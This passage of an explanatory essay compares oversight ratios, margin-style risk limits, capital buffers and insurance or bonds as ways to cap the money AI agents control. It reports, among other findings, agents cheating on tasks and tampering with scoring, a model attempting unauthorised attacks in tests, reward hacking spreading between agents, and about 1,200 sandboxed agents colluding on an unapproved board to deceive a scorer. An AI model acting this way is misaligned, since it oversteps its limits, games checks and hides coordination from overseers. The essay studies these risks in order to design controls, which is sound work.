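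Another Federal Reserve governor, Barr, voted against the change. In a separate *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule* (2025), he objected that the cut for subsidiaries was unnecessarily large and weakened the backstop, and he doubted that it would make the government bond market more resilient. The staff concede in their memo that banks could use the change to borrow more against assets whose risk the other rules understate, which is the problem a leverage ratio is supposed to guard against.

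Both sides wanted to keep the ratio but disagreed about how high it should be. For AI agents, this suggests setting the minimum low enough that a company with sensible ceilings on its riskiest payments would normally meet it comfortably. The minimum would then constrain companies whose oversight had fallen far behind their exposure, without pushing everyone else towards riskier payments.

### When agents multiply faster than reviewers

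A minimum ratio would matter most to a company whose agents were multiplying. Naito starts from the condition that review work (V × L) must not exceed reviewer time (C), and proves that steady hiring can't keep up with compound growth. Let s be capacity divided by workload at the start, g the yearly growth rate of the workload, and a the capacity added each year as a share of its starting level. If there is spare capacity at the start, it runs out after t years, when

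(1 + g)^t = s × (1 + a × t).

The left side is multiplied by the same factor every year, while the right side grows by a fixed amount. The left side therefore eventually overtakes the right, however large the initial spare capacity.

Suppose a team starts with twice the capacity it needs and its workload grows by 30% a year. Without any hiring, it is overloaded after

ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3 = 2.6 years.

This is the source of Naito's figure for the time gained by doubling capacity. If the team also hires 10% of its original number every year, overload comes after about 3.9 years. Permanently removing 95% of the workload would delay overload by 11.4 years. Slower growth helps the team more, since halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

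A minimum ratio limits how fast exposure can grow. Once the company is at its 20% minimum, a 10% increase in verified oversight capacity allows only a 10% increase in exposure. The company can still grow quickly if its oversight grows as fast.

Naito's model is uncalibrated, and it leaves out hospitals where a fixed staff uses AI for diagnosis, because a hospital, unlike a patent office, controls its own caseload. The purchasing company is more like the hospital, so the proof shows that its reviewers would be overwhelmed if it let its agents multiply while hiring at a steady pace, but does not predict that this will happen. There is some evidence that overload does harm. Naito cites research finding that when promotion left US patent examiners less time for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity.

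Software could help reviewers keep up, since a company can copy a checking program as easily as an agent. If a program checked all 2,000 daily purchases and caught 30% of planted errors, it would add 600 purchases to verified capacity, compared with 192 from the four employees. Naito objects that where a person is accountable for the result, somebody still has to verify the checker. A ratio could accommodate both views by giving automated checks credit only for the share of errors they catch in tests.

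The maximum load per reviewer that Reid and colleagues propose, which they call a reviewer capacity threshold, is a more modest limit. An organisation would set it separately for each level of risk and track warning signs, including:

- how long requests wait in the queue
- how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many they approve per hour
- how often they escalate or overrule a decision
- how many planted errors they catch

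The thresholds are meant to stop reviewers from approving things by reflex when they are tired or trust the agents too much. Reid and colleagues also want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent or withdraw its access, because catching an error may achieve little if they can't do either.

A reviewer threshold does not necessarily limit exposure, though. The company's four reviewers already spend a sustainable six minutes on each purchase they check, so they could pass such a test while 88% of purchases went unchecked. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, which is sensible for cheap supplies that the company can return. But if the company put too many purchases in that category, it could keep adding agents without giving its reviewers more work. The ratio counts those purchases as exposure, so the company could not grow this way without more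 oversight.

The ratio also depends on the size of each purchase. With purchases of $50 it would fall to 0.96%, a change that a plain spending cap would not reflect. Unfortunately, if the agents combined their orders into purchases of $1,000, the ratio would double to 19.2% without any extra reviewing.

Part of that improvement might be real, because there would be fewer purchases to check. But if a $1,000 order contained twice as many items and took twelve minutes to review instead of six, the reviewers would manage only 120 a day and the ratio would return to 9.6%. Naito expects patent applicants to respond to limits on the number of applications in the same way, by putting more into each one. When the European Patent Office began to charge extra for applications with many claims, the number of claims fell but the breadth of protection did not. An operator would therefore have to remeasure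 review times whenever its agents started to place larger orders.

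## The case for limits that rise and fall with measured risk, as in margin

Unlike a fixed ceiling or a minimum ratio of oversight, a rule modelled on margin would let a company run more agents if they were safer. If the company with 200 purchasing agents switched to a model that lost half as much money on bad purchases, it could run twice as many agents under this rule. Under the other two, its ceiling would still be $1 million a day and its ratio would still be 9.6%.

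The argument for tying limits to measured risk is that limits exist to prevent losses, and two agents with the same spending power can differ greatly in how much they are likely to lose. A limit that ignores this difference gives a company no reason to pay extra for a safer model.

An unweighted ratio gives a company an incentive to shift money into riskier payments. A risk-based limit would also weaken that incentive, because riskier payments would use up more of the company's allowance.

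Risk-based limits can also adjust quickly. If a faulty update causes losses on Monday morning, the limit can fall by that afternoon, while a regulator might need months to revise a fixed ceiling. This speed can do harm, though, if many companies have to cut back at once. Agents also produce evidence quickly. The company's 200 agents generate 1,600 agent-hours of records in an eight-hour day, whereas bank supervisors may wait decades for a second crisis to learn from.

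AI developers and governments increasingly accept a loose version of this idea, in which people relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable. Amazon Web Services, for example, recommends that companies start with mandatory human oversight, expand an agent's autonomy in stages and reduce it automatically after a security incident. A margin rule would define those stages numerically.

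### How much models differ

Risk-based limits are worth the trouble only if some agents are much safer than others. The best public evidence comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched in December 2026. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios, in which Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

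| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can distinguish it from Grok 4.7 but barely from Gemini 4 Neon. These results would support a few broad bands of permission better than a finely graded limit for each model.

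The developer's name is a poor guide to the band. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Newer models aren't always safer either. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did, in tests with the safeguards that normally block such attacks switched off. An operator would therefore need new test results for each version before carrying over an old limit.

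Deciding which test should set the limit is harder. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection, where malicious text hijacks an agent, according to Faisal. A purchasing agent reads invoices and web pages from strangers, so this resistance may matter more than honesty about test scores. Limits based on cheating alone could give the most money to an agent that fraudsters can easily fool.

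Cheating rates also leave out how much each incident costs, and an operator needs to know both the size and the frequency of losses to set a limit in dollars. The rates may be too low as well. AISI treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' records can miss cases.

### How a clearing house sets margin

A clearing house starts with past price changes. Suppose a wheat contract covers 5,000 bushels, and on 99% of past days the price moved against the holder by no more than 30 cents a bushel. If the clearing house needs one day to close out a defaulter's position, it should collect

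5,000 × $0.30 = $1,500

of initial margin per contract. A trader with $30,000 of collateral could hold 20 contracts. If wheat prices became twice as volatile, the margin would rise to $3,000 and the same collateral would support only ten.

The CFTC's rule 39.13 (eCFR, *Risk management*) requires margin to cover losses at a confidence level of at least 99%, so losses should exceed the margin no more than about one time in a hundred. The confidence level does not limit how large those losses can be.

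The **close-out period** is the time the clearing house needs to get rid of a defaulter's position. The rule sets a minimum of one day for futures and five days for many swaps, and clearing houses must use a longer period if the product requires it. To convert a one-day figure to a longer period, risk managers often multiply it by the square root of the number of days. If each day's price change is independent of the last, and rises are about as likely as falls, some changes cancel out, so the likely loss over four days is only twice the likely loss over one day.

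The clearing house must revalue every position at least once each business day to set **variation margin**. If wheat falls by ten cents, the buyer of one contract pays $500, and the $1,500 of initial margin remains available for the next fall. Initial margin therefore has to cover only the losses between the last payment and the end of the close-out.

A trader with related positions may get a margin discount. Somebody who has bought crude oil and sold gasoline, for example, usually gains on one when the other loses. But rule 39.13 allows the discount only if the relationship is significant and reliable. Establishing that takes both statistical evidence and a conceptual reason for the relationship, such as one product being a major input into the other. A clearing house is not allowed to offset one customer's positions against another's.

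The clearing house then has to **back-test** its model by comparing the margin it required with the losses that positions actually produced. It must do this at least monthly, and daily for products in volatile markets, using at least the previous 30 days of data. Thirty days is very little data for a 99% standard, because a model that covered only 95% of days would get through a 30-day test without a breach about one time in five. The rule also requires stress tests under extreme but plausible conditions, and a yearly review by somebody who did not build or run the model.

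Besides margin, the CFTC requires a clearing house to limit each member's risk relative to the member's financial resources or the clearing house's own, although a member can exceed this limit by posting extra margin. The clearing house can also impose position limits, forbid a member to add positions, or force it to reduce them. Supporters of risk-based limits for AI agents can therefore accept a fixed ceiling as well, as long as it isn't the only rule.

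### A margin rule for the purchasing company

Suppose the company decides it can afford to lose $20,000, its loss allowance, before somebody stops a faulty agent. It estimates from its records that an agent loses at most $100 on bad purchases in 99% of working hours. People need four hours to notice a fault, confirm it and withdraw the agent's access.

If each hour's losses were independent, the square-root rule would give

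$100 × √4 = $200 per agent.

If a fault persists until somebody fixes it, the loss is

$100 × 4 = $400 per agent.

The second figure is the better starting point. An agent with an outdated price list will overpay on every order until somebody replaces the list. The square-root rule also relies on good hours to cancel out bad ones. That makes sense for wheat prices but not for purchasing mistakes, which rarely make money.

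At $400 each, the $20,000 allowance covers 50 agents. The company could run 100 if it used a model that lost half as much per hour, or all 200 if people could stop a faulty agent within one hour instead of four.

The rule's most attractive feature is probably that it measures oversight by how long it takes to stop an agent, so the company gets credit for alarms and shut-off switches as well as for reviewers. If the company dismissed reviewers and faults went unnoticed for eight hours, the limit would fall to 25 agents.

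The company could copy variation margin by deducting losses from the allowance every day. After a $2,000 loss on Tuesday, it would have $18,000 left, enough for 45 agents, until it topped up the allowance. But while the price of wheat is available every day, a company may not find out for weeks that a supplier never shipped the goods, and until then the agents' limit would be too high.

A 99% standard can also miss the most serious losses. Suppose that in any hour each agent had a 1 in 200 chance of sending its whole $5,000 allowance to a fraudster, and otherwise lost nothing. Because it would lose money in only 0.5% of hours, its 99th-percentile loss would be zero and it would need no margin. Yet 200 such agents would together lose an average of $5,000 an hour. Even if they failed independently, the group's 99th-percentile hourly loss would be $20,000, from four frauds. The company would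 have to estimate losses for the whole group and keep a separate ceiling on rare, expensive mistakes.

The available data suggest that agent losses do have this shape. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public user reports of misbehaving agents. Of these, 40.7% involved no real damage and 3.4% involved irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model classified them. The collection also lacks dollar amounts and a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, so an operator would have to record both itself to calculate a 99th-percentile loss.

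### Faults that agents share

The largest uncertainty in the calculation is whether agents fail together. If each of the 200 agents can lose $400 and their faults are independent, few will fail at the same time, and the square-root rule gives

$400 × √200 ≈ $5,700.

If all 200 run on the same faulty model, the company could lose

$400 × 200 = $80,000.

A $20,000 allowance would limit the company to 2,500 agents if their faults were independent, but to only 50 if they all shared the same fault.

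Most real cases probably fall somewhere in between. Let n be the number of agents, L the loss to cover for each one, and ρ the correlation between any two agents' losses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Under the same simplified assumptions, the loss to cover for the group is

L × √(n + n × (n − 1) × ρ).

| Correlation between agents | Loss to cover for 200 agents |
|---|---|
| 0 | $5,700 |
| 0.01 | $9,800 |
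| 0.1 | $25,900 |
| 1 | $80,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 is weak enough to overlook in a few months of records, but it raises the requirement more than fourfold. An operator that estimated correlation during a quiet period would therefore probably set its limit much too high.

The CFTC's approach to discounts suggests that the company should add up its agents' losses in full unless it has both data and a good reason to expect that the agents won't fail together. It has no such reason for 200 copies of one model with the same instructions and tools. The case for a discount is stronger when agents use different developers' models and different payment systems, although the same fake invoice might still fool all of them.

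Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on tasks with an automated check they could cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it still cheated. Cheating also carried over to a new problem with no earlier work to copy, where the rate was 70% among agents that had once seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen an empty record. Vaid measured cheating rather than money lost, but the results make it hard to defend the assumption that agents act independently when they can read one another's work.

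Separate accounts and sandboxes may not keep agents independent. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, supposed to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board. They were looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A margin model that treated them as 1,200 separate risks would have been badly wrong.

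### Baxi's tiers of permission

Nobody yet sets agents' limits with a full margin model, but two proposals from 2026 apply the same principle. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) would let an agent handle more money if it does well on tests of how reliably it behaves under pressure. Scores on ordinary capability benchmarks would not count.

Each agent takes three tests:

- **Constraint compliance** tests whether the agent still follows its instructions when the tester compresses the text to different lengths. The worst result counts.
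- **Epistemic robustness** tests whether it accepts invented facts during a five-turn conversation.
- **Behavioural alignment** tests whether it reconsiders its position on an ethical dilemma when someone challenges it.

Each of the three scores puts the agent in a tier, and the agent may do only what the lowest tier allows. Baxi calls this a weakest-link gate. The bottom tiers allow small, pre-approved tasks, while the top ones allow an agent to start sub-agents or modify itself. The budget rises with each tier. A poor result on a separate measure of hallucination (confident answers beyond what the model knows) forces the agent to retake all three tests but does not directly change its tier.

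Baxi doesn't specify the thresholds, so these numbers are invented. Suppose scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 unlock budgets of $500, $5,000 and $50,000. An agent that scores 0.95, 0.92 and 0.72 on the three tests gets a budget of $5,000, because its lowest score reaches only the second tier. Using the lowest score rather than the average of 0.86 is sensible, because an agent that spots every false claim but ignores its spending instructions is still dangerous.

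Certification also wears off. After time t, the score that counts is

certified score × e^(−λt),

where λ sets the speed of decay. At 1% a week, the agent's 0.72 falls below 0.7 in just under three weeks, and its budget drops to $500 until it passes again. Baxi describes the decay as slow at first and faster later, but the formula does the opposite. Agents that only just pass would need constant retesting.

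Agents also face random audits, especially in the higher tiers, and an agent that fails one loses its tier immediately. Any change to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its architecture cancels the certificate. This rule covers suppliers' updates to the model, but a change to the agent's instructions or tools would go unnoticed, even though it could make the agent much more dangerous.

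The delegation rule is one of the better parts of the design. An agent may pass a task to a sub-agent only if the sub-agent has its own certificate for that tier. The first agent remains liable for violations, and the system records the delegation. A chain of agents gets the tier of its lowest-rated member, so a highly rated agent can't pass its permissions to an untested one.

Baxi's main theorem is that an agent's economic exposure never exceeds the budget ceiling for its tier. But the first step of the proof assumes that each tier enforces its ceiling, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. Baxi leaves the difficult part, how to enforce the ceiling, to future work, and suggests methods such as deposits of computing resources and payments held in escrow.

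The theorem also defines exposure as the total penalties in an agent's current contracts, which can be far less than the harm the agent could do. If a contract carries a $500 penalty and gives the agent write access to supplier records, the agent could redirect a million dollars of payments and its exposure would still be $500. Because the theorem covers one agent at a time, it also does not limit the combined losses of 200 certified copies of the same model.

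Another theorem claims that the system as a whole never becomes less safe as it grows, and this one is false as stated. Baxi measures overall safety as the agents' average robustness, weighted by exposure. Suppose the only agent has a robustness of 0.9 and an exposure of $100,000. If a second agent joins with a robustness of 0.6 and an exposure of $50,000, the average becomes

(0.9 × $100,000 + 0.6 × $50,000) ÷ $150,000 = 0.8.

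The proof shows that a newcomer's own contribution is never negative, but not that it keeps the average from falling.

The gate, the expiry dates and the delegation rule could still be useful without these theorems. Baxi acknowledges that the design needs simulations or a pilot, and nobody has tried it in practice. It would also need a separate link to oversight, because the tests measure only the agent, and the company's agents would keep their tiers even if it dismissed all four reviewers.

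### Mehta's buffers for AI laboratories

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) bases its proposal on Basel III's risk-weighted capital rules rather than on margin. The proposal covers AI systems that leading laboratories use internally, where few rules apply. Riskier systems would need larger buffers, in the form of more testing and tighter operating controls, not money.

The main measure is **effective compute-at-risk**:

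C × A × R.

C is the computation used to train the model. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, also from 0 to 1, based on how many users and other systems it could affect. A powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models.

Mehta works through an invented case, Model X, a research agent with about 400 users inside a laboratory. Its training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, its autonomy is 0.70 and its reach is 0.15, which gives

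3 × 10²⁶ × 0.70 × 0.15 = 3.15 × 10²⁵.

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X seems to fall below it. But the laboratory has disclosed only part of what the agent can access, so Mehta uses the upper ends of the plausible ranges, 0.85 for autonomy and 0.25 for reach. The result is 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts Model X in the strictest tier. A laboratory that reveals less gets a tighter limit, which is a good answer to the problem that operators know more about their agents than anyone else.

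The second measure is **weighted red-team hours**, the time people have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Mehta multiplies each team's hours by weights for its independence and its access to the model.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| National AI safety institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
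| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, and Model X's 1,680 hours of testing fall short of that once weighted. The weights are placeholders, and they leave a loophole. The laboratory could reach the threshold with about 1,370 more hours of testing by its own staff and no further outside testing.

Hours also measure effort rather than results, so a team that missed every fault would earn as much credit as one that found them all in the same number of hours. Mehta could multiply each team's hours by the share of planted faults it finds, as verified oversight capacity does for reviewers.

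The third measure is an **alignment robustness score** from 0 to 1. It reflects how consistently a model refuses harmful requests, follows policy and uses tools with restraint when conditions change or somebody attacks it. Model X scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, because its behaviour gets worse on long tasks.

Model X would then lose write access to the laboratory's software pipeline until an independent audit, and could write to outside systems only if they were on an approved list. The laboratory could not give it more users or tools, and would have to arrange an independent evaluation. Because few test hours and low robustness each tighten the controls, the laboratory can't avoid them by testing less.

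Mehta would also tighten requirements across the industry when AI capabilities advance unusually fast. A **Capability Surge Index** would track how fast total compute-at-risk grows at the most important laboratories, along with progress on agent benchmarks and any dangerous capabilities that models reach. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index openly and give reasons, but the index would not set the buffers automatically. The coordinator would also watch for shared weaknesses, such as an attack that works on models from two laboratories.

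Mehta's way of measuring autonomy works against this purpose. If another laboratory released a system twice as autonomous as the previous record holder, Model X's autonomy range would halve, its upper estimate would drop to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the model would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Limits on existing models would loosen just as the industry became more dangerous. A fixed reference point, such as the most autonomous system of a particular year, would avoid this.

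Mehta admits that the comparison with banking has gaps, and the paper reports no experiments. Banks have sometimes chosen assumptions that understate their own risk. To guard against similar gaming, Mehta would require laboratories to publish both their own figures and figures from a standard table, so that outsiders could see any difference. Independent auditors could challenge the inputs, and laboratories would face penalties for serious misreporting.

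The standard table would also set a floor, as in banking. Under the latest Basel rules, the figure a bank uses for its risk-weighted assets can't be less than 72.5% of the standard calculation, even if its own estimate is lower. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank has to use $72.5 billion.

A floor that high would greatly reduce the reward for safer agents. If the table treated all models alike, an operator with the safest agents could get a limit at most 38% above the standard one, even though Gray Swan's cheating rates differ almost eightyfold. To keep the benefit of risk-based limits, the table itself would need to distinguish between models, using test results that neither the operator nor the developer produced.

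## The case for making someone liable in money, through collateral and insurance

A regulator that caps agents' spending, or sets a minimum ratio of oversight, has to pick a number, and nobody has good evidence for what it should be. Supporters of financial liability would instead limit what agents control to what somebody has agreed to pay for if things go wrong.

The company with 200 purchasing agents already bears its losses when it spends its own money. Suppose it buys for clients instead, with their money. If it put up $50,000 and an insurer covered the next $450,000, its agents could control $500,000 a day, enough for 100 agents at $5,000 each. To run all 200, it would need another $500,000 of backing. Both amounts of backing assume that somebody would notice a fault within a day.

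The main attraction of financial liability is that whoever sets the limit pays for getting it wrong. An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk and loses customers if it overestimates it. The insurer also has a reason to ask about oversight. If an insured company dismissed three of its four reviewers, the insurer could raise the premium or reduce the cover without waiting for a new rule.

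Liability also compensates victims, which ceilings and ratios don't do. At present, victims may get very little. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a business that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000, even if an agent deleted its whole customer database.

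### How a clearing house shares out a loss

When a trader can't pay, a clearing house covers the loss with different people's money in a fixed order, called the **default waterfall**. An EU regulation of 2012, which the UK kept after Brexit, sets this order:

1. the margin that the defaulter posted
2. the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, a pool that all members pay into
3. a set amount of the clearing house's own capital
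4. the other members' contributions to the default fund

When a member defaults, the clearing house may not use the other members' margin to cover the losses. Its own capital absorbs losses before their contributions to the default fund do, so it has a reason to collect enough margin.

In September 2018, members of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden had to cover part of another trader's losses. Einar Aas had bet that the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices would narrow. On 10 September it widened by 17 times its normal daily change, according to Nasdaq, and Aas could not meet a margin call.

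Four members bid for his position in an auction. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (Bank for International Settlements, 2018) reports that the loss exceeded his collateral by €114 million. Nasdaq Clearing paid the first €7 million. The other €107 million used up almost two-thirds of the members' €166 million default fund.

Members received notices on Thursday 13 September and had only until the following Monday to refill the fund, according to Nasdaq's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing buffer after power* reported that any member that failed to pay would itself have been in default. The members paid in full.

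BIS points to ordinary problems with the margin, although Nasdaq described the price move as a "Black Swan". Nasdaq had given Aas a 50% margin discount on the assumption that the two prices would keep moving together, and it charged him nothing extra for holding a large part of a shrinking market. By contrast, when Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, closing out its $9 trillion portfolio of interest rate swaps in London used only about a third of the margin held. *Nasdaq whacked with $36 million fine over Aas default* reports that the Swedish regulator later fined Nasdaq Clearing SEK 300 million over its supervision and margining of Aas.

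The episode weakens the claim that people with money at stake set limits well. Nasdaq Clearing chose the margin but bore only 6% of the loss. An insurer of AI agents would need to keep a much larger share of the risk it accepts.

A shared fund for AI agents would also be harder to refill. Nasdaq's other members could pay because they had not made Aas's bet. If 166 companies ran agents on the same model, one faulty update could cost all of them money on the same day.

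### The Agentic Risk Standard

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for handling money in jobs done by AI agents. The rules depend on what the customer could lose.

If an agent makes a set of slides, the customer risks only the fee. A third party holds the fee in **escrow** and releases it to the agent's provider only after an evaluator has approved the work.

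Exchanging currency is riskier, because the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can check the result. The fee still goes into escrow, but the customer can also pay a premium to an underwriter, who promises to repay covered losses up to a limit. The underwriter may require the provider to post collateral. In the paper's example, a customer changing $10 into Canadian dollars pays a $2 fee and a $0.20 premium, and the provider posts $1 in collateral.

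The agent receives the $10 only if both of these conditions hold:

- **Approval:** The customer or the underwriter has approved the release. If an AI assistant is acting for the customer, the assistant must approve it too.
- **Cover or override:** Either the underwriter has agreed to cover the job and the customer has paid the premium, or the customer has signed an override that accepts the whole risk.

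Once the customer has paid the premium, no person has to approve the release, because the underwriter's approval is enough. The Agentic Risk Standard doesn't cap what agents control, because a customer who thinks the premium is too high can use the override to hand over any amount without cover.

Hua, Peng and colleagues tested the design in a simulation of 5,000 jobs. Half the jobs involved less than about $55, though a few were far larger, and the average chance of failure was 15%. Let M be the money involved, D the provider's collateral, p the underwriter's estimate of the chance of failure, and λ the loading, an extra charge for costs and profit. The premium is

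p × (M − D) × (1 + λ).

For a $100 job with $40 of collateral and a 10% chance of failure, the premium would be $6 without a loading and $9 with a 50% loading.

Each simulated customer looked at 100 of the provider's past jobs and bought cover if the expected loss exceeded the premium. The underwriter demanded more collateral for jobs that seemed riskier. Providers refused 10% of the time when the demand was negligible and 90% of the time when it equalled the full amount. After a refusal, half the customers went ahead without cover and the rest cancelled.

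With no loading, customers chose cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. With a 100% loading, they chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. The underwriter stayed solvent at every tested loading of 10% or more.

These reductions overstate what customers save, because the simulation does not count premiums in customers' losses. With no loading, customers pay about as much in premiums, on average, as the underwriter pays them. Most of their real saving would therefore come from the providers' collateral.

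Those results also assume that the underwriter knows the true risk of every job. When it mistook every risky job for a safe one, it charged no premium, covered 82% of jobs and finished $67,483 in debt. Customers' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter underestimated risk like this, because the simulation let it keep paying after its money ran out. A real underwriter would have gone bankrupt and been unable to pay later customers.

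Collateral helped keep risky jobs from going ahead. Failures fell by about 31% when the collateral requirement started at low levels of risk and rose gradually, compared with 7% when it started at higher levels and rose steeply.

Hua, Peng and colleagues did not calibrate the simulation to real failure rates, and they regard the main obstacle as estimating risk rather than moving the money. The simulated jobs also failed independently, so the results do not account for a faulty update that affects every agent at once.

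### Bonds for damage that money can repair

An operator can also set money aside as a bond to compensate people its agents harm. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes this only for damage that somebody can measure and largely repair. If an agent deletes too much of a customer's database, for example, software first restores a backup. The bond then pays for any remaining loss, using a formula both sides agreed on before the agent acted.

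Before each new action, the bond must be at least

open exposure + the largest possible payout for the new action.

An operator with a $10,000 bond and $8,000 of open exposure could let an agent start only something that might cost at most $2,000. Unlike the Agentic Risk Standard, this actually limits what agents may do.

In tests on a database, bonds cut uncompensated harm by 49.8%, give or take 12.6 percentage points, compared with permission checks and local repairs alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues built the system on a blockchain, but ordinary escrow run by a single company achieved the same reduction, so the blockchain is useful mainly if customers don't trust that company to pay.

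The bonds do not cover leaked data, irreversible transfers or damaged reputations, which leaves a large gap for a purchasing company. A bond could pay to repair supplier records that an agent had corrupted, but not to replace $5,000 that the agent had irreversibly sent to a thief.

Somebody also has to establish what the agent did. In the system that Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built, a provider deposits money behind promises that software can check, such as never paying a merchant outside an approved list. As the agent works, the user receives signed fingerprints of its records, so the provider can't secretly change the records. If the user files a claim, the provider automatically loses unless it produces the records within three days.

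Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The detection rate rose to 79.8% when agents recorded approvals and important actions as structured data instead of leaving them in the conversation. The false-positive rate was about 7% in both cases.

A user who proves a claim may still not recover the full loss, because each promise pays a fixed amount. The reserve can also run short. If a provider deposited $10,000 behind a promise with a $1,000 payout, the deposit could cover ten claims at once, but an eleventh user would have to wait for the provider to add money.

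### Whether stakes prevent cheating

Supporters of liability also expect it to prevent harm. Hu and Chen (2025), in *Insured Agents*, propose that an insurer deposit a stake on an agent's behalf. The insurer charges a premium, gets access to the agent's private logs and loses the stake if the agent misbehaves. Hu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium, so that nobody gains by departing from it alone, if three conditions hold:

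- **Access to justice:** 2L + B > F
- **Solvency:** S ≥ L
- **Deterrence:** A + V > G

L is the victim's loss, B is the bond each side posts in a dispute, and F is the verifier's fee. S is the insurer's stake, A is the agent's deductible, V is the value of its future business, and G is what the agent gains by cheating.

The access condition hardly matters, because the loser of a dispute pays the fee. The deterrence condition is more revealing, because it omits the insurer's stake. A $1 million stake can compensate the victim, but only the deductible and the loss of future business discourage the agent from cheating. An agent that could gain $5,000 by cheating and had a $1,000 deductible would be deterred only if its future business were worth more than $4,000.

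The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. If the verifier caught cheating only 63.6% of the time, as in the benchmarks, the deductible plus the value of future business would have to exceed about $7,900 instead of $5,000. Hu and Chen acknowledge that insured agents may take more risks and that the riskiest agents have the most reason to buy insurance.

Large deductibles are expensive for honest agents. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent that can steal money it handles, abandon its identity and start again under a new one. With some of their sample values, an agent that handles $100 can earn an honest fee of $6 or steal $70 and pay $5 to start again. Suppose that tying up money costs 5%. Ignoring future business, a stake of x removes the gain from cheating when

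$70 − x − $5 = $6 − 5% × x,

which gives a stake of about $62. Keeping that much money locked up would cost an honest agent $3.10, more than half its fee.

In the full model, which accounts for future business, larger stakes generally make cheating profitable in fewer situations. But they can also lead honest agents to put in less effort, because a good reputation becomes less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. They suspect that a stake costing more than the fee could make cheating more attractive, but they leave that case to future work. The model isn't backed by field data, but the trade-off seems hard to avoid.

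Both models assume that the agent calculates what it stands to lose, which describes a dishonest operator better than an AI system. An agent that overpays because its price list is out of date, or obeys malicious text in an invoice, is not considering the deductible, and it owns nothing that an insurer could take. In Vaid's experiments, even seeing a reviewer reject a cheat did not reliably stop agents from cheating.

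Liability can still give the operator a reason to choose a safer model or hire more reviewers. The incentive helps only if the operator knows how to make its agents safer.

### Insurance on sale in 2026

Small American companies can now buy insurance for their agents. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell launched in November. It covers a customer's own losses, and claims against the customer, if, for example, an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or exposes data. A company that had never defined its agents' authority might struggle to show that one had exceeded it, so the policy gives companies a reason to set limits.

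Cowbell sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis. In the US, this generally means that state guarantee funds won't pay claims if the insurer fails.

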